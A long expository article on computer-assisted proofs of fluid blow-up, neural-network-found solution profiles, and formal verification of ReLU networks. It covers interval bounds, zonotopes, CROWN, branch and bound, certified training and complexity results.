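A change of variables makes the problem manageable. The equation dy/dt = y² shows the idea. Its solution y = 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T, but (T − t)·y equals 1 throughout. In the fluid, the vorticity ω, or local rate of rotation, approximately follows the pattern

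ω(t, x) ≈ (1/(T − t)) · ω̄(x/(T − t)^2.92),

where ω̄ is a fixed shape called the profile. Each time the remaining time halves, the vorticity doubles and the structure becomes about 7.6 times narrower. In coordinates that zoom in at the same rate, the profile doesn't move, so a question about infinite growth becomes a question about a steady state. Near the wall the flow also approximately follows the simpler Boussinesq equations, so the profile depends on only two variables.

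Chen and Hou (2026), in *Analytic Finite-Rank Corrections for Singularly Weighted Estimates*, explain the strategy. They compute an approximate profile and derive the equations for the difference between the true flow and this profile. They then show that the difference stays small. If E measures its size, the estimate they need has the form

dE/dt ≤ −λE + CE² + ε.

Here λ is the rate at which the equations damp small differences, C bounds the nonlinear effects, and ε comes from the residual of the profile. If 4Cε < λ², the right-hand side is negative at some value of E, and a difference that starts below that value can never grow past it. With λ = C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side at E = 0.5 is −0.15. With ε = 0.3, the argument fails because the right-hand side is positive for every E.

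This is the same quadratic as in the square-root example, where λ was 1, C was 1/1.4 and ε was 0.0143. Here, though, Chen and Hou show that the true flow stays close to the approximate profile until the singularity forms, not that an exact profile exists, which is why their title has "nearly self-similar". The condition they actually use is a local version of 4Cε < λ², which allows a much larger residual far from the singularity than close to it.

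Proving that λ is positive takes much more work. Close to the point where the singularity forms, one component of the difference grows at a rate of about 0.5. The flow also carries it outwards, however, at a rate of about 0.5 in the slower direction. Chen and Hou therefore multiply the difference by a weight r^(−γ), where r is the distance from that point. The weight falls as the difference moves outwards, so the weighted difference grows at a rate of at most about

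0.5 − 0.5γ.

With γ = 3, which is roughly the weight in the proof, the rate is −1 and the weighted difference decays.

Such a weight is infinite at r = 0, so the difference has to vanish there at least as fast as r³. Computed functions don't do this exactly. At a distance of 10⁻⁶, the weight multiplies an error of 10⁻¹⁶ by 10¹⁸, turning it into 100. Chen and Hou remove such errors with explicit correction terms, derived from Taylor expansions, that cancel the unwanted terms exactly. They also considered measuring the difference by its derivatives instead of using weights. That would have taken at least 14 derivatives, and they judged that computing a profile accurate to that many would be extremely difficult.

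The velocity at each point also depends on the vorticity everywhere else. Standard theory doesn't bound this dependence sharply enough, and many textbook arguments give constants that nobody can compute. Chen and Hou bound the most singular part with sharp inequalities derived for the purpose. They approximate the rest with a finite-rank operator, whose output is always a combination of finitely many fixed functions. They simulate how the equations change each of these functions and rigorously bound the simulation error. As with the coefficients above, the computer handles a finite part and analysis covers the remainder. Hou, Wang and Yang have since used this technique to prove that certain weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction to Euler's, are not unique.

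### Profiles found by neural networks

A physics-informed neural network represents the unknown function in an equation. It takes a position or a time as input and outputs the function's value there. Training adjusts the weights to make the residual of the equation small at many sampled points, so it requires no data apart from the equation and conditions such as symmetry. Such networks used to be too inaccurate for proofs. An early one for the Boussinesq equations reached an error of about 10⁻³.

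Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, made neural-network approximations far more accurate and used them to look for singularities that simulations miss. A stable singularity still forms if the starting flow changes slightly, but an unstable one needs exactly the right starting flow, so a simulation that advances in time drifts away from it. The team avoided this by training networks to represent the steady profile directly. They did so for the Boussinesq equations with a wall, for flow through porous media, and for a one-dimensional model that Córdoba, Córdoba and Fontelos introduced.

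| Equations | Profiles | Largest residual found |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional model | Stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ |
| One-dimensional model | Second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Porous media | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

These residuals are the largest values on a dense grid of points, so the residual could be larger between the points. Wang and colleagues also checked that the nth unstable profile has n directions in which small differences grow, as they expected. This is good evidence that the profiles exist, but it doesn't prove that any of them does. The team thinks computer-assisted proofs currently require an accuracy of about 10⁻¹³, and reported that a proof for the first unstable profile of the one-dimensional model was in preparation.

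Such a proof can work even when the solution is unstable. The number √2 is an unstable rest state of the equation dx/dt = x² − 2, since any x slightly above it keeps growing, but this did not affect the calculation with T. The Newton–Kantorovich argument needs an invertible derivative, whereas the estimate for E needs damping in every direction.

### Trapping a solution between two networks

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, turn network solutions into rigorous bounds for equations of the form du/dt = f(t, u). One of their examples is the logistic equation, a model of population growth:

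du/dt = u(1 − u/2), with u = 0.5 at t = 0.

The method is to find a lower curve that starts no higher than the solution and whose slope is never greater than the slope the equation gives at that height, and an upper curve that starts no lower and whose slope is never less. If the solution reached the upper curve, that curve would be rising at least as fast at that moment, so the solution couldn't cross it. Here both curves can be constant. A constant curve has slope 0, and the right-hand side is 0.375 at u = 0.5 and 0 at u = 2, so a solution that starts between 0.5 and 2 stays there forever.

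To get tighter curves, Tanaka and Yatabe train one network to approximate the solution and two more to give the gaps between that approximation and the curves below and above it. They build the gap networks so that their outputs always lie between 0 and a chosen tolerance. A program then divides the time from 0 to 10 into 100 pieces and uses interval arithmetic to check both inequalities on each piece, halving any piece where the check is inconclusive. Training the gap networks took 3 to 15 minutes, and checking took a few seconds.

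With tolerances of 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64, at least 98% of the attempts passed after 300 rounds of training at each of four network depths. At 1/128 the success rate fell to between 13% and 25%, and at 1/256 no attempt passed. The approximations were probably off by between 1/256 and 1/128, so a narrower corridor could not contain the solution. Failing at such a small tolerance doesn't mean that an approximation was wrong.

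The check matters because the networks sometimes fail. Without a strong enough extra penalty during training, many of them converged to a wrong curve. The mistake was easy to see here because the logistic equation has a known formula for its solution. Most equations have no such formula, but the interval check works the same way. Tanaka and Yatabe apply it to an equation with time-varying coefficients and to one whose solution becomes infinite, where the check gives rigorous bounds on the blow-up time. All their examples have a single input, time, so cutting the domain into pieces takes little computation.

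### A certified residual for a water wave

In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) studied waves that travel over deep water without changing shape, under both gravity and surface tension. Their networks reproduced three known families of steep waves and found new candidates, some with a dent in the crest. They chose one steep wave to certify, for which the network's largest sampled residual was 1.52 × 10⁻⁷. They reduced this to 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁴ by training further networks, each on the error left by the previous ones, and then applying a final round of Newton's method.

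Before certifying anything, they replaced the network with a fixed sum of cosines up to cos 150u and treated its stored coefficients as exact fractions. The statement to prove was then about one explicit formula, and the rest of the argument did not use the network or its training.

Their program encloses the residual and its first six derivatives at each of two million grid points. Taylor's theorem then covers the gaps between the points, which are about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ wide. The remainder in each gap is at most 6 × 10⁻⁴³ times a bound on the seventh derivative, so even a bound of 10²⁵ would add less than 10⁻¹⁷. The surface-tension term contains a square root and a division, which turn a finite sum of cosines into an infinite one. The program bounds the tail of this sum analytically, and the bound shrinks as a power of the number of grid points. It also proves that the denominator is never below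 0.344, so the division is always possible.

The residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere along the wave. This bound is about nine times the largest sampled value, and most of the difference is an allowance for uncertainty in the calculation. The run took just under three hours.

The theorem bounds only the residual. Shavit and colleagues write that it is "not an existence or uniqueness theorem" for an exact wave nearby. In the square-root example, it corresponds to proving that |f(1.4)| is at most 0.04, without bounding the slope. Finishing the proof would require bounding the inverse of the linearised wave equation and controlling the nonlinear terms. If the bound on the inverse were 1,000, for example, the first Newton step would be at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁰. No one has proved such a bound yet, so a wave equation could in principle be like x² + 0.0001 = 0, which has a small residual at x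 = 0 but no real solution.

### An Euler profile without a wall

Chen and Hou's theorem depends on the wall of the cylinder. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) points out that a theorem about fluid that fills all of space answers a different version of the question. In September 2026, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar reported using a neural network to find a profile for that version (*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*).

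They too replaced the network before certifying anything, in their case with splines, which are polynomials joined piece by piece. The derivatives of a polynomial are straightforward to bound, whereas bounding those of a network would have required separately verifying the software that evaluates and differentiates it. For one of the profile equations, the residual of the splines is at most 0.0037 over the whole computational domain, and at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ near the point on which the stability analysis centres.

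*Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026) reduced the stability proof to a large but finite list of constants and inequalities that a computer would still have to certify. If these hold with enough margin, a singularity follows, but nobody could know in advance whether they would. In the simple inequality for E, with C = 1 and ε = 0.001, the damping rate λ would have to exceed 0.063. A profile with weaker damping could not be used in the proof, however well it matched the equations elsewhere.

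Replacing the equations with a large matrix and computing its eigenvalues gives an estimate of the damping. Duruisseaux and colleagues explain that this isn't a proof, because the matrix represents only finitely many slowly varying disturbances, and an unstable one might be among the rest. Without a bound on those omitted disturbances, the eigenvalues could be misleading.

Ganeshram and colleagues say the remaining work is mainly computational, but allow that some estimates may need sharpening. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) was more cautious, calling the profile a promising candidate but writing that the rigorous demonstration of stability was "still lacking" and might take enormous computational and theoretical effort.

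Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved in November 2026, with heavy AI assistance, that smooth solutions of the Euler equations in three dimensions can blow up even without a wall. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) treats flows that repeat periodically in space. It constructs a sequence of approximate solutions whose residuals tend to zero and shows that they converge to an exact one, so it doesn't have to validate one particular approximation. These proofs don't establish whether the September profile is stable.

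Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, a question that had been one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Tao, the proof follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. It starts from a numerical approximation that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then uses rigorous perturbation theory to obtain an exact solution.

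### When the finder need not be trusted

A neural network's answer comes without an explanation, and two training runs can produce different answers. Neither is a problem for these proofs, because the equation defines what counts as a solution independently of the network, and a checker can test any candidate against it. If the network finds nothing useful, only some computing time is lost. Mathematicians can therefore use search methods that they don't understand, including ones that usually fail.

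An untrusted source can safely supply a candidate solution, but any checking code it supplies must itself be checked before use. A large language model helped Shavit and colleagues write both their interval program and a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. They argue that the result doesn't depend on the model's reliability, because interval arithmetic encloses the numbers and Lean checks the deductions. This is true of the deductions, but Lean accepts the two final numerical bounds as assumptions and doesn't recompute them. It would therefore not catch a mistake that the model had introduced into the interval program.

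The same approach works for AI systems whose outputs can be tested precisely. If a system proposes a formal proof or a timetable that must satisfy listed constraints, we can check each proposal and discard the bad ones without knowing anything about the network. But there is no equation that an image classifier's label "cat" must satisfy, and a bad output from a controller that steers a vehicle may do damage before anyone can discard it. In such cases we want to know in advance how the network behaves on every input it might receive. The proofs for the wave and the Euler profile help less with this, because in both cases the researchers replaced the network with a simpler formula before they proved anything, and someone who intends to deploy a network has to prove things about the network itself.

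## How are interval methods applied to a trained neural network?

To bound a trained network's outputs with intervals, a program needs one rule for the linear layers, which compute weighted sums and add constants, and another for ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Each unit that applies ReLU is called a neuron.

Suppose each input xⱼ of a linear layer lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. A weighted sum of the inputs is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower bounds and inputs with negative weights are at their upper bounds. Let W⁺ be the table of weights with the negative ones set to zero, and W⁻ the table with the positive ones set to zero. Then

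- new lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- new upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where b holds the constants. For x₁ in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7], the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.7, 0.5]. ReLU never decreases, so its rule is to apply it to both endpoints, which gives [0, 0.5].

Interval bound propagation repeats these two rules up to the output. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) stores each interval as a centre and a radius. Each linear layer is applied to the centre as to any other input, while the radii are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. The intervals widen quickly because taking absolute values stops large weights of opposite sign from cancelling in the radius, as they can in the centre.

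### A network with two neurons

Consider the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so y lies in [0, 1] when x lies in [−1, 1]. Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. In interval arithmetic, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], both ReLUs lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The property is true, but this computation doesn't prove it. The upper bound of 2 is another instance of the dependency problem, since reaching it would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

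Cutting the input range at 0 removes the overestimate. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. The same bound holds for x in [−1, 0]. The position of the cut matters, because a cut at 0.5 leaves the piece [−1, 0.5], where the upper bound is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

We can also avoid cutting by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its endpoints (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which is (z + 1)/2. Therefore

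ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these gives y ≤ 1, because x cancels. This is the exact maximum.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 1.5? | Proves y ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals on [−1, 1] | 2 | No | No |
| Intervals, cut at 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Intervals, cut at 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Straight lines, no cut | 1 | Yes | Yes |

All the better methods for networks use lines, cuts or both.

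### Zonotopes

Affine arithmetic applies directly to neural networks. It stores each quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns. Verification researchers call the resulting sets zonotopes, after their geometric shape. Linear layers cause no overestimation, because a weighted sum of these expressions has the same form.

ReLU causes none either if the sign of its input z is certain, since its output is then z or 0. The difficult case is an undecided neuron, whose input may lie on either side of zero, so that l < 0 < u. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe a common rule for it, which replaces ReLU(z) with

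λz + μ/2 + (μ/2)e, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(u − l).

Here e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The expression covers the band between two parallel lines, one joining the endpoints of the ReLU graph and one passing through the origin. In the two-neuron network, λ and μ are both ½, so ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + ¼ + e₁/4 and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + ¼ + e₂/4. Their sum is ½ + (e₁ + e₂)/4, which gives the exact range, [0, 1].

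In larger networks, recording the dependencies can give much narrower output intervals than plain interval arithmetic. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, tested a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons on input intervals 0.02 wide. Plain interval arithmetic gave output intervals about 1,089 wide on average. Recording the dependencies with the same band reduced the average width to 1.2 and increased the computation time from 0.058 to 0.092 seconds on an ordinary processor.

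### CROWN and its backward pass

The lower edge of the zonotope's band falls below zero, although ReLU never does. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, lets the two edges have different slopes, as does the closely related DeepPoly. For an undecided neuron,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

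where α can be any number from 0 to 1. DeepPoly chooses 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.

Singh and colleagues work through a small network that shows how to use these bounds. It has inputs x₁ in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7], two neurons

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and a score for each of two classes, s = p + q + 0.5 and t = 2p − q − 1. The property to prove is that s always exceeds t. Intervals put s in [0.6, 2.3] and t in [−1.3, 1.6]. These ranges overlap, so comparing them proves nothing.

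CROWN starts from the quantity that matters, the difference between the scores, and works backwards to the inputs:

1. The difference s − t is −p + 2q + 1.5.
2. To bound this from below, we need an upper bound on p, because its coefficient is negative, and a lower bound on q. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative here, so p equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. For q we can use the lower line with slope 0, so q ≥ 0.
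3. Substituting gives s − t ≥ 1.5 − x₁ − x₂.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.7, where it equals 0.2.

Since 0.2 is positive, the property holds. This bound is also the true minimum, because s − t equals 0.2 at that point. In a deeper network, the program repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient. It ends with a single linear function of the inputs. Each input occurs only once in this function, so evaluating it over a box adds no overestimation beyond what the lines introduced.

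The methods don't form a strict ranking. For s − t, the zonotope gives a lower bound of only about 0.12. Plain intervals give 0.2 if the program subtracts the scores before computing bounds, as Gowal and colleagues do in the last layer. This removes the dependency in that layer only, whereas CROWN's substitutions go back through every layer.

The lines for each neuron depend on its bounds l and u, so CROWN first has to find these, usually by running a separate backward pass for every neuron. Using intervals for this step would take less computation, but it can make the final bounds much looser. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) replaced some of these inner bounds with interval ones in order to divide a network between two graphics processors. The final bounds hardly changed for a network with two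 layers of 256 neurons, but they moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

### Optimised slopes

In the example with two scores, slope 0 for q gave the exact answer. Slope 1 would have given a lower bound of −0.6, and the proof would have failed. The best slope depends on the question, so no fixed rule is always right.

The two-neuron network shows what there is to gain. With slope α₁ for ReLU(x) and α₂ for ReLU(−x), the lower bound is

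y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x,

which can be as low as −|α₁ − α₂| for x in [−1, 1]. Slopes of 1 and 0 give −1. Any two equal slopes give 0, which is exact.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find good slopes by gradient ascent. Their program repeatedly calculates how the final bound would change with each slope, then moves all the slopes a little in the direction that improves it. This method is now called α-CROWN, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time without having found the best values. The approximate inverse in the validation theorems didn't have to be the best one either.

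An older approach uses a linear programming solver, which finds the maximum or minimum of a linear expression under linear constraints. For an undecided neuron with input z and output v, the constraints are v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and the upper line, which together enclose a triangle. Star sets, a generalisation of zonotopes, can also represent this triangle, but they need a solver to compute the bounds. If the bounds l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give the same final bound as the solver. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it also adjusts the slopes used to compute l and u. It also runs efficiently on graphics processors, unlike standard solvers.

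### Keeping the tilted shape

The methods described so far work best when each pixel can change independently, so that the inputs fill a box. A specification may instead limit the straight-line distance from the original image, so that the inputs fill a ball. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times as far for an image with 784 pixels.

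*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes the looseness that comes from enclosing the set of possible neuron inputs in a larger, simpler shape from the looseness that comes from choosing poor lines over that shape. For boxes, α-CROWN's lines are already as good as any, so all of its loss in a layer comes from the box. An earlier method by some of the same researchers used upright ellipsoids as well as boxes. But a linear layer usually tilts an ellipsoid, and enclosing a long, thin, tilted ellipsoid in an upright one adds a lot of empty space.

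Their new method keeps the tilted set as "this linear layer applied to the previous set" instead of replacing it with an upright one. The same remedy avoided the wrapping effect for the turning square. The set is exact for the input to the first layer of neurons, but in later layers it includes the error that ReLU introduces. Finding the best lines over such a set would normally require an optimisation that takes a great deal of computation, so Chiu and colleagues use stricter conditions that take less computation to check. The resulting lines are valid but not always the best possible. On all five image classifiers they tested, the method certified more images than earlier methods had.

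### Exact solvers

Linear bounds alone can't settle every question about a ReLU network, but exact answers are possible because the network reduces to one linear function once we know which neurons have positive inputs. If the signs of n neurons' inputs are undecided, there are at most 2ⁿ cases, so a program could in principle check them all.

Reluplex, a solver from 2017, treats the two cases of each neuron as alternative sets of linear constraints and delays choosing between them for as long as possible. Zhang and colleagues report that it could take several hours to find the smallest change that alters the answer of a small network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Later solvers search differently. Marabou 2.0 measures how badly a candidate solution violates the ReLU rules and tries to reduce the total violation to zero. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states that turn out to be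 impossible, so it never examines them again. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such records in later, related questions, since a combination that is impossible on one box of inputs is also impossible on any smaller box inside it.

Mixed-integer programming hands the choice to a general-purpose optimiser. It gives each undecided neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and describes the neuron's output v by

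v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ ua, v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The conditions force v to be 0 if a = 0 and to equal z if a = 1. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, they allow exactly the triangle described above. The solver starts from this relaxed problem and then searches for solutions in which every a is 0 or 1. Tight bounds from CROWN help by shrinking the triangles and by reducing the number of undecided neurons, each of which needs a variable.

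### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the program first calculates a quick-to-compute bound on the property over the whole input set. If that bound proves the property, the program stops. If not, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each part, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers recompute the neurons' bounds after each split to keep the number of cases down.

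Splitting the input box works well when there are only a few inputs. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes processing tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor. The lines also fit better on smaller boxes, so most regions need only a few cuts. Images have too many inputs for this, so verifiers usually split neurons instead, considering the inputs that make z positive separately from those that make it negative. In the two-neuron network, splitting either neuron cuts the input range at 0, where the function bends, whereas splitting the range directly might have cut it at 0.5.

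The program also has to decide which neuron to split. A common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the largest estimated improvement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, also test a rule that computes quick bounds for a few promising candidates before choosing one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the choice of neuron as the main factor in how large a network the search can handle.

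After a neuron is split, the backward pass still evaluates its bound over the original input box, which includes inputs the split has excluded. On the branch where x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x, so if the slope for ReLU(−x) is 0, the pass gives y ≥ x. Over the original box [−1, 1], the lower bound is therefore −1, even though x cannot be negative on this branch. Here we could shrink the box to [0, 1]. But with two inputs in [−1, 1] and a split that requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, shrinking doesn't help, because the smallest axis-aligned box around the remaining half of the square is the whole square.

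β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the missing condition to the bound itself. On the branch where x ≥ 0, the product βx can't be negative for any β ≥ 0, so y ≥ x − βx is also true there. With β = 1 the lower bound becomes 0, which is exact. The program adjusts one such multiplier for each split neuron, together with the slopes, and again every allowed value gives a valid bound. Before this, verifiers usually called a linear programming solver on every branch, which was far slower.

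The multipliers also deal with empty branches. Suppose one split requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x ≤ 0.3. No input satisfies both, so there is nothing to prove, but ordinary bound propagation still returns a bound. If that bound is too low, the program may split every neuron and still not finish. Xu and colleagues pointed out that this can make branch and bound incomplete, and used a linear programming solver to detect such branches. With multipliers, the program can add β(0.5 − x) and β(x − 0.3) to the lower bound, since neither could be positive on the branch. Their sum is 0.2β, which grows without limit as β increases, so the program can discard the branch.

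Verifiers start with the steps that need the least computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes a deliberately simple tool that searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these gives an answer. More powerful tools then use branch and bound. One of them, vibecheck, combines most of the methods described here. Two researchers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second in the competition.

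### Training a network to be easy to bound

All of these methods analyze a network that has already been trained. In certified training, engineers use the bounds during training so that the finished network is easier to verify.

Gowal and colleagues do this with plain intervals. For each training image, their program computes an interval for every score over all permitted changes to the image. It then constructs the worst case, using the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label. If "cat" is correct and its score lies in [3, 7], while "dog" lies in [1, 4], the worst case is 3 against 4, and the network fails even though its answer for the unchanged image may be right. Training minimises

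κ × (error on the image) + (1 − κ) × (error in the worst case).

Training starts in the ordinary way, with κ at 1 and the permitted change at zero. The program then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises the permitted change to its target. The results are worse if the permitted change isn't raised gradually. Interval bounds take little compute, so one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds for a small digit classifier, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training.

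Training had produced a network on which the crude interval bounds worked surprisingly well. With changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, they failed to certify 8.21% of the test digits, only slightly more than the 8.05% that a much slower procedure based on mixed-integer programming failed to certify.

Training with intervals also penalises functions that are correct but hard to bound. Suppose we want the two-neuron network to compute |x| and to have a provable upper bound of 1.5. It already satisfies y ≤ 1.5, but its interval bound is 2. Training can lower the interval bound to 1.5 by reducing both output weights from 1 to 0.75, but the network then returns 0.75 at x = 1, where the right answer is 1.

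Tighter bounds would avoid this particular loss, but Singh and colleagues explain that such bounds complicate the training problem, and the optimiser may then find a worse network. Tighter bounds also take more computation, because the program has to recompute them at every training step. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable with any bounds, since the specification itself can conflict with accuracy. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but inaccurate.

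### What rigorous numerics has that this lacks

Most of these techniques have close counterparts in rigorous numerics:

| For neural networks | In rigorous numerics |
|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Natural interval extension |
| Zonotopes | Affine arithmetic |
| CROWN's backward pass | Rewriting a formula so that each variable occurs once |
| Optimised slopes and multipliers | Choosing the approximate inverse in a validation theorem |
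| Keeping the tilted set | Storing a rotation and a box separately |
| Splitting the input box | Subdivision |
| Splitting neurons | Tucker's splitting of rectangles between the two exits of the cube |
| Certified training | None |

Engineers can change a network to make it easier to bound, as they do in certified training. This is an advantage over computer-assisted proofs about the Lorenz equations, where the equations can't be changed. However, many network verifiers omit the directed rounding that a rigorous computation needs.

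A larger difference is that theory reduced the Lorenz problem to a finite list of checks before Tucker's program ran, and nobody has supplied a comparable theory for trained networks. Their layers have different weights, so a check of one layer doesn't carry over to the next. No known law lets the verifier ignore most neurons, so it has to bound every neuron that could affect the answer.

A Lipschitz constant is the nearest thing to a general shortcut. It is a number L such that changing the input by d never changes the output by more than L × d. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an L that is valid for the whole network and all inputs. For the two-neuron network, this product is 2, but the true value is 1. Since y is 0 at x = 0, a constant of 2 proves only that y ≤ 2, the same bound that intervals gave. In deep networks the product is usually far too large to be useful.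 In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) compute much tighter constants for small regions with full control of rounding errors, but they class their own method as "validated, but not scalable".

A general theorem about an image classifier is also hard to formulate. Tucker could describe his region with coordinates that had a meaning in the equations, but a single pixel has no fixed meaning, and nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures of cats. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same answer for all inputs within a given distance of one image. Tucker's squares covered every state to which trajectories in the region could return, whereas a local robustness proof covers only the inputs near one image, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

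## Why do the methods break down as networks and inputs grow?

Bound propagation and branch and bound work well on small classifiers and usually fail on large ones. A network can be large because it has many inputs, many layers, or many undecided neurons, and the calculation can also need more memory than a graphics processor has. Each of these makes a proof harder to compute for a different reason, and a network that is huge in one respect can still be easy to verify.

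### Many inputs

Cutting the range of each input into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two inputs, 100,000 for five, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image. A graphics processor can bound a network's output over 100,000 boxes in a few batches, so splitting is a practical way to verify a controller with five inputs. For the image, even one cut per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

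Having many inputs is not a problem if the function is linear. We can find the exact maximum of a weighted sum over a box in one pass, even with a million inputs, by setting each input with a positive weight to its upper bound and each input with a negative weight to its lower bound. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a network without ReLUs is linear, so we can quickly settle the usual questions about it with linear programming.

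In a ReLU network, the number of inputs limits how many linear pieces the network can have. In a single layer of 100 neurons with two inputs, each neuron switches on or off at a line in the plane, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. With five inputs, the limit is about 79 million. With 100 or more inputs, every combination of on and off can occur, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰.

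For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power h × d. A simple exact method lists the regions and solves a linear program in each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, so five inputs are manageable for a small network but may not be for a wide one.

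### Undecided neurons

With n undecided neurons, a verifier may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases. Thirty such neurons give about a billion cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Branch and bound usually avoids most of these cases, but there is strong evidence that no method can always do so. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

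The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex stated this result, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found mistakes in its proof. One part of the construction was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted every input in between. Their corrected proof translates the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C".

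Give each letter an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. For n letters, the network computes

y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (one penalty for each clause).

Each absolute value needs two neurons, as in the two-neuron network, and reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. For "A or not B or C", the penalty is

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, a clause's penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output is therefore n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is 0, which means the input solves the puzzle. So the property "y is always less than n/2" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 300 letters and 1,000 clauses gives a network with only 1,600 neurons in one hidden layer, so a verifier that always settled such networks quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

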